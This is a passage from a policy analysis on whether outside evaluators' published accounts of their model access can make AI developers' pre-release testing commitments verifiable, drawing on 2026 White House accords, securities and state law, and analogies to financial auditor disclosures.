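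The White House accord of 29 September is public, but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary, though President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, outside assessment, and a board-level committee to review progress.

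In December the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December, but that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also don't commit anyone to disclosing what the auditor could see. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract, then give the auditor very little access.

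### How an evaluator's account could become evidence

Laws against misleading statements could make an access statement useful in court, though this argument is analysis and doesn't describe a decided case. The class action Duball mentions over the Hugging Face attack is about the intrusion itself, under California's computer-fraud law.

Suppose a developer claims in its transparency report that "a specialist evaluator tested the final model extensively and found no serious biological risk". The evaluator then discloses in an access statement that it had three days with an early checkpoint, that the checkpoint refused half its questions, and that the developer turned down its request for a helpful-only version.

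Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that the report was materially false or misleading. The word "final" is wrong if the evaluator is right about the checkpoint, and "extensively" is at least an exaggeration. The refused request also weakens the good-faith defence, because it suggests that someone at the company knew about the limits. An email from the evaluator correcting the draft before publication would weaken that defence much more.

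The attorney general would know from the access statement which records to request, but the statement wouldn't prove the case alone. The developer could argue that the evaluator was mistaken, and a court would want testimony, contracts and server records. A private confidentiality clause would not normally stop a court from ordering the evaluator to testify.

Investors could bring a separate case if the developer sold them shares. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, bans false statements of important facts and statements that mislead because of what they omit. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. A developer that never mentioned outside testing would therefore be much safer from such a case than one that described three days of outside testing as "extensive".

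Investors usually have to explain in detail why a statement was misleading before they can demand the company's internal documents. An evaluator's dated account could give them that detail. Investors would also have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss. If the share price didn't move when the truth came out, they would have little to recover.

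Anthropic's stock market listing makes such a case easier to imagine, because the company's business depends on its models and a serious safety problem could affect its value. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for years, but it has so many other products that a misleading sentence about one model's testing would matter less to its investors. If a false statement were in the prospectus for a share sale, some buyers could sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's prospectus warned that errors, misalignment or security exploits could have real-world consequences, but a general warning wouldn't excuse a false claim about a test already done.

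The cases examined earlier would be weak grounds for a lawsuit. For example, OpenAI omitted SecureBio's remark about weakened refusals in GPT-5.5 but published SecureBio's broader doubts about the safeguards, so a court could easily find that readers had enough warning.

These laws may also encourage developers to say less, because a vague claim about unnamed testers is much harder to prove false in court than a specific one. Developers' lawyers might become more reluctant to let evaluators publish dates that could be cited in a lawsuit.

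### Duties on the evaluator itself

None of these rules requires an evaluator to publish its access conditions. The EU code lets a developer have its evaluators tell the regulator what access they had. Illinois will require an auditor's report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, but the developer redacts and publishes that report. US securities rules provide for a letter from the former auditor when a company changes its financial auditor, but none of the AI rules has an equivalent for evaluators. If an evaluator's contract forbids it to disclose how many days of access it had, no legal duty to publish overrides the contract.

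## Do access statements make a testing commitment verifiable?

A testing commitment is verifiable if an outsider can tell from public evidence whether the developer kept it. The commitment has to be worded firmly enough that some possible event would clearly break it, and the public needs facts to compare with that wording. Evaluators can supply many of those facts by describing their access, but they can't correct weak wording, because developers and governments write the commitments.

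To verify a testing commitment, outsiders also need to be able to read it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that because the White House keeps the terms of its testing framework secret, people outside the process will have to trust what it and the companies say happened.

### What developers have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas such as misuse and national security. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), adds that the testing would happen before release.

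The promise covers only models that are more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. That means almost every leading model released today if "current" refers to July 2023, but only models more powerful than everything else on the market if it refers to the day of release. A developer that skipped outside testing for a small model that was unusually capable in biology could therefore argue that it had not broken the promise.

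The Seoul commitments of 2024 are looser about outside testing. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, as recorded in the ETO AGORA policy database, has developers assess a model's risks before deploying it and "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". A developer could decide that outside results weren't appropriate for a particular model, or consider an alarming result and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking the promise. The separate Seoul promise to disclose how outsiders take part is easier to check, because readers can look for the disclosure, but its phrase "if at all" lets a developer answer that no outsiders took part.

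In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and if such testing is available and feasible. Outsiders can't see that judgement. If OpenAI released a model without outside testing, they couldn't tell whether it had broken its promise or had decided that the conditions weren't met.

This kind of wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, which made it hard to determine whether they had kept their commitments. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores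 depend on the researchers' judgement and choice of weights. But the researchers calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so a company could evidently make firmer commitments than any has made so far.

The White House accord of September 2026 shows how much a deadline can help. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether their internal controls were working. Without a deadline, a company could have put off the assessment indefinitely.

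The December deadlines removed that excuse for some of the steps. According to Stan, each company must announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December, so anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether it has. Each must also have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January, but outsiders can't see these standards unless someone publishes them. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January deadline, so a company that missed it could still say it had tried.

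### What an access statement settles

A full testing commitment would cover five things: that testing happens, when it happens, which model is tested, what access evaluators get, and how the results affect the release. None of the promises above covers all five. The table shows how far an access statement would settle each.

| Part of the promise | What the evaluator can establish | What stays open |
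|---|---|---|
| Testing happened | That it tested a model | Whether anyone else did |
| When | The dates of its own access | When staff began using the model internally |
| Which model | The label it was given and how the model behaved | Whether the public got the same checkpoint |
| With what access | The versions, tools and information it had | Whether that was enough, if the promise sets no minimum |
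| Effect on release | When it reported its findings | What the developer did with them, and why |

An evaluator's access statement is enough to verify some testing commitments. METR's log of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs to 14 November 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 19 November. Anyone who trusts METR can conclude that an outsider tested the model before release, as the 2023 commitments required.

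A single evaluator can show that a developer kept a promise to have "outsiders" test its model, but it can't show that the developer broke the promise, because someone else may have tested the model. Google acknowledged that UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Even if the institute published the exact date, Google could answer that another tester had the model earlier. If Google had promised to give UK AISI the model before release, the institute could have shown in one sentence that Google broke the promise. A developer may therefore do more for verification by naming its evaluators in the commitment than an evaluator can by adding detail to its access statement.

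Evaluators can also correct the record by stating that they had no access. In 2024 METR's homepage, quoted by AI Lab Watch, described some "informal" pre-deployment evaluations with developers but said METR did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. This was good evidence against the common belief that METR routinely tested new models. But METR's confidentiality rules now discourage such denials, so the public can't count on getting them.

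The dates allow only a limited check of the fifth part. Findings that an evaluator delivered after the launch can't have affected the decision to launch, while earlier findings may have. METR gave OpenAI an interim report six days before the release of GPT-5, but readers can't tell from this whether anyone who could have delayed the release took the report into account. To check that, they would need to know in advance which results would stop a release, and then learn from the evaluator what it found.

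*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations make sense only alongside regulations that don't exist, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. The first claim is largely right about this part of a commitment, since a developer under no obligation to act on a result can ignore it. But it seems too strong as a general claim. Anthropic revised parts of a risk report after METR's questions, and OpenAI fixed jailbreaks that testers had reported, though both companies could have refused.

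### "Meaningful" access

No one can check a promise of "meaningful" access until someone defines how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues make this complaint about the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Even if METR published a list of every system it opened at Anthropic, two careful readers could still disagree about whether the oversight was meaningful.

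People could accept SecureBio's dates and still disagree about whether its six weekdays with GPT-5.5 were meaningful access, because proposed thresholds differ widely. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes giving evaluators a checkpoint at least a week before release, a minimum that OpenAI easily met. The EU code's guide is 20 working days, far more than SecureBio had. Apollo Research considers "employee-equivalent access" necessary for meaningful testing, and a week with two checkpoints falls far short of that.

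Some of these thresholds are also much easier to check than others. Anyone can count working days, but "employee-equivalent" is as vague as "employee-like". In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum is more precise, asking for the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior employees have when they do comparable risk assessments. An outsider would still need someone with inside access to make the comparison, as Transluce did when it called its access "not comparable" to the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

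*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests another threshold, which is that evaluators inside a company should publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Anyone could check this from the publication dates alone, and if six months passed without a report, they could see that the threshold had not been met.

A developer held to a numerical threshold may be tempted to meet the number and neglect everything else. It might allow 20 working days but set the rate limit so low that the evaluator can run each test only once. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and think the top two aren't yet feasible,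 so no developer could honestly promise the highest level today.

With current methods, a developer could make a promise that is easier to check, such as: "Two evaluators, which we name here, will have the release checkpoint and a helpful-only version for at least 20 working days, ending a week before the public can use the model. Both may publish their access conditions." With an access statement from each evaluator, an outsider could check everything in this promise except whether the evaluators had the release checkpoint, since both would probably be relying on the developer's label. The developer could also keep the promise and still ignore the results.

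### Can readers learn from silence?

No law makes evaluators publish their access conditions, but in theory competition might. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who know the quality of their goods will reveal it even without a legal duty, because buyers will think badly of those who stay silent. This is now a standard argument about disclosure.

Suppose five developers gave evaluators four, three, two, one and zero weeks with their latest models. Readers know the five figures but not which developer each belongs to, and they start by assuming that a developer that doesn't disclose its figure gave the average, two weeks.

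1. The developers that gave four and three weeks are better than that, so they let their evaluators publish the figure.
2. The silent developers are now those that gave two, one and zero weeks. Their average is one week, so the developer that gave two weeks discloses as well.
3. Only one and zero are left, with an average of half a week. The developer that gave one week discloses.
4. The developer that gave no time is the only one still silent, and readers know what its silence means.

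A developer gains by disclosing its figure whenever that figure is above the average for developers that haven't disclosed. As long as the undisclosed figures differ, at least one is above their average, so another developer has a reason to disclose. If AI developers behaved this way, readers wouldn't need a disclosure law, because they could treat every missing figure as zero.

The argument assumes that disclosure has no downside, that nobody can lie, that readers know when a developer could disclose, and that they draw the right conclusion when it doesn't. These conditions often don't hold in AI testing. For example, disclosure can have a downside because a dated statement could be used in a lawsuit.

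Confidentiality clauses undermine the assumption that a developer could disclose. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five durations. In each pair, one developer can let its evaluator speak, and the other has a confidentiality clause that nobody is willing to reopen, perhaps because it also protects a partner company. Readers can't tell which of the two has the clause.

The five developers with gag clauses stay silent however much time they gave their evaluators, and they gave ten weeks in total. If the free developers that gave one week and zero weeks also stay silent, the seven silent developers gave eleven weeks in total, an average of about 1.6 weeks each. The free developers that gave two, three or four weeks disclose because they gave more than this average. The other two gave less, so they have no reason to disclose, and readers credit even the one that gave no time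 with about 1.6 weeks.

A gag clause also protects developers that never needed one, because readers can't tell whether a developer is unwilling or unable to disclose. Publishing the evaluator's right to speak would help. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is publicly known to let it explain the limits of its work, so if Apollo left those limits out of its reports, readers could reasonably ask why. It is harder for readers to allow for an evaluator that stays silent because it hopes to test the developer's next model.

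Readers also fail to draw the conclusion that the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory. One player saw a number from one to five and could show it to a second player or hide it. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second for more accurate ones. The first players tended to show high numbers and hide low ones, but the second players guessed too high when the number was hidden.

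Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels voluntarily, but many fattier ones did not. After it, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that some shoppers had made a similar mistake and not realized that a missing label was a sign of high fat. People who study system cards are probably more suspicious of missing information than those shoppers were, but most of a developer's customers never read a system card.

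Even suspicious readers struggle when every statement uses its own terms. The five developers above differ in a single number, measured the same way for all of them. Real access conditions differ in many ways, and a developer can approve disclosure of only the flattering ones. If an evaluator had a helpful-only model for three days, the report might describe the model in detail but omit how long the evaluator had it. Readers will notice the omission only if they expected the report to include that information. A fixed list of items to fill in would make the omission obvious.

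Without such a list, it is risky to infer much from an omission. METR's and SecureBio's accounts of GPT-5.6 Sol leave out dates. Under the theory, this should mean that both had very little time, but OpenAI may have become more cautious about dates, or nobody may have thought to include them.

### Lessons from company auditors

US securities rules already require something like an access statement when a public company changes its auditor. The company normally has four business days to file a public notice on Form 8-K. It must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any significant disagreements between them over roughly the last two years, including disagreements about the scope of the audit. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with this account, and file that letter publicly.

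The rule is useful partly because it requires companies to answer specific questions. A company that leaves out a disagreement has given a false answer, and its former auditor is about to reply in public. OpenAI checked its GPT-5 summaries with evaluators only in private. A public reply to fixed questions would have made it easier to catch the omissions found in three of the seven pairs of accounts compared earlier.

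Research suggests that investors react when these notices contain bad news. Smith and Nichols (1982) found that share prices reacted negatively when companies disclosed disagreements with a departing auditor. Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan (2003) found a negative reaction when the disclosed problems concerned the reliability of the company's accounts. Both studies measured the reaction to the disclosure as a whole, so they don't show how much the auditor's letter adds.

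Most of the letters are short and routine. The auditor typically agrees with the statements about itself and has no basis for commenting on the rest. Expecting a public reply still gives a company a reason to be accurate, but this effect is hard to measure because the letter looks the same whether or not that expectation deterred a false statement.

A departing auditor can still cause great alarm. Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer in October 2024, and the company disclosed in a notice that the firm was no longer willing to rely on management's statements. The shares fell by about a third in a day. A special committee of the board later reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management. Investors quickly learned from the notice that the auditor had lost confidence in the company, but they could not tell from it whether the auditor was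 right.

Auditors must also disclose serious limits on the scope of their work. If a company withholds records that an auditor needs, the auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and explain why. The Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept the accounts in either case, so a company that restricts its auditor may be unable to meet its filing duties.

The biggest difference between auditing and AI testing is that an auditor's statement of inadequate access can keep a company from filing valid accounts. An AI evaluator can write that it had two days and no helpful-only version of the model, and the developer can still release the model, though the statement may embarrass the company. If AI evaluators had the same power as auditors, developers would have a much stronger reason to provide access, and evaluators would have to be more careful about calling it inadequate.

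An auditor's departure is also visible, because every listed company needs an auditor. But a developer can stop inviting an evaluator without announcing it. The evaluator's name is then missing from the next system card, and neither side has to explain why publicly. A rule modelled on Form 8-K could require the developer to explain the change and ask the evaluator whether it agreed with the explanation. The rule would work only if developers had to name their evaluators, which would rule out the unnamed testers in some current system cards.

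A US oversight board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can punish those firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. At present, the main check on an evaluator's account of its access is the developer, which can object if the evaluator claims to have had three days when it had ten. That works well against exaggerated complaints, but it doesn't protect readers from an access statement that makes the testing look better than it was, since the developer would have no reason to object.

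### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluators' results are useful now that companies have promised them access. Its title states a serious objection to using access statements as a check. An evaluator could have every checkpoint for six months and still use poor tests, or test for the wrong danger, and its access statement would look excellent.

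*Validating Claims About AI*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, recommends that policymakers ask what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. An access statement helps a little with the second question and hardly at all with the others. For example, readers who knew exactly what access METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol might still not have known which of METR's three time-horizon estimates to believe.

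A developer might also use its evaluators' access as publicity. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company that advertised its evaluators' "employee-like access" could lead customers to think the evaluators had approved the model, even if their report was full of warnings.

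An evaluator's access is the evidence needed to check a testing commitment, because the commitment is a promise about what the developer will let outsiders do. If a developer promised 20 working days of access and the evaluator reports six, the developer broke its promise, however good or bad the tests were. Access is not evidence that the model is safe.

Access also limits how much a good test can prove, as the earlier calculation of detection rates showed. Excellent methods can't make up for a model that refuses every question, so readers need to know about the access as well as the methods. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum lists access as one of five conditions and also asks evaluators to be open about their methods and findings.

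This reply doesn't help with a broader promise. If a developer claims that outsiders have confirmed its model is safe, an access statement can show that they had too little access to confirm it, but not that they were right. People may also still mistake good access for a good result. Evaluators can reduce that risk by stating which conclusions they couldn't reach with the access they had, as SecureBio has promised to do, and by stating their findings next to any description of their access.
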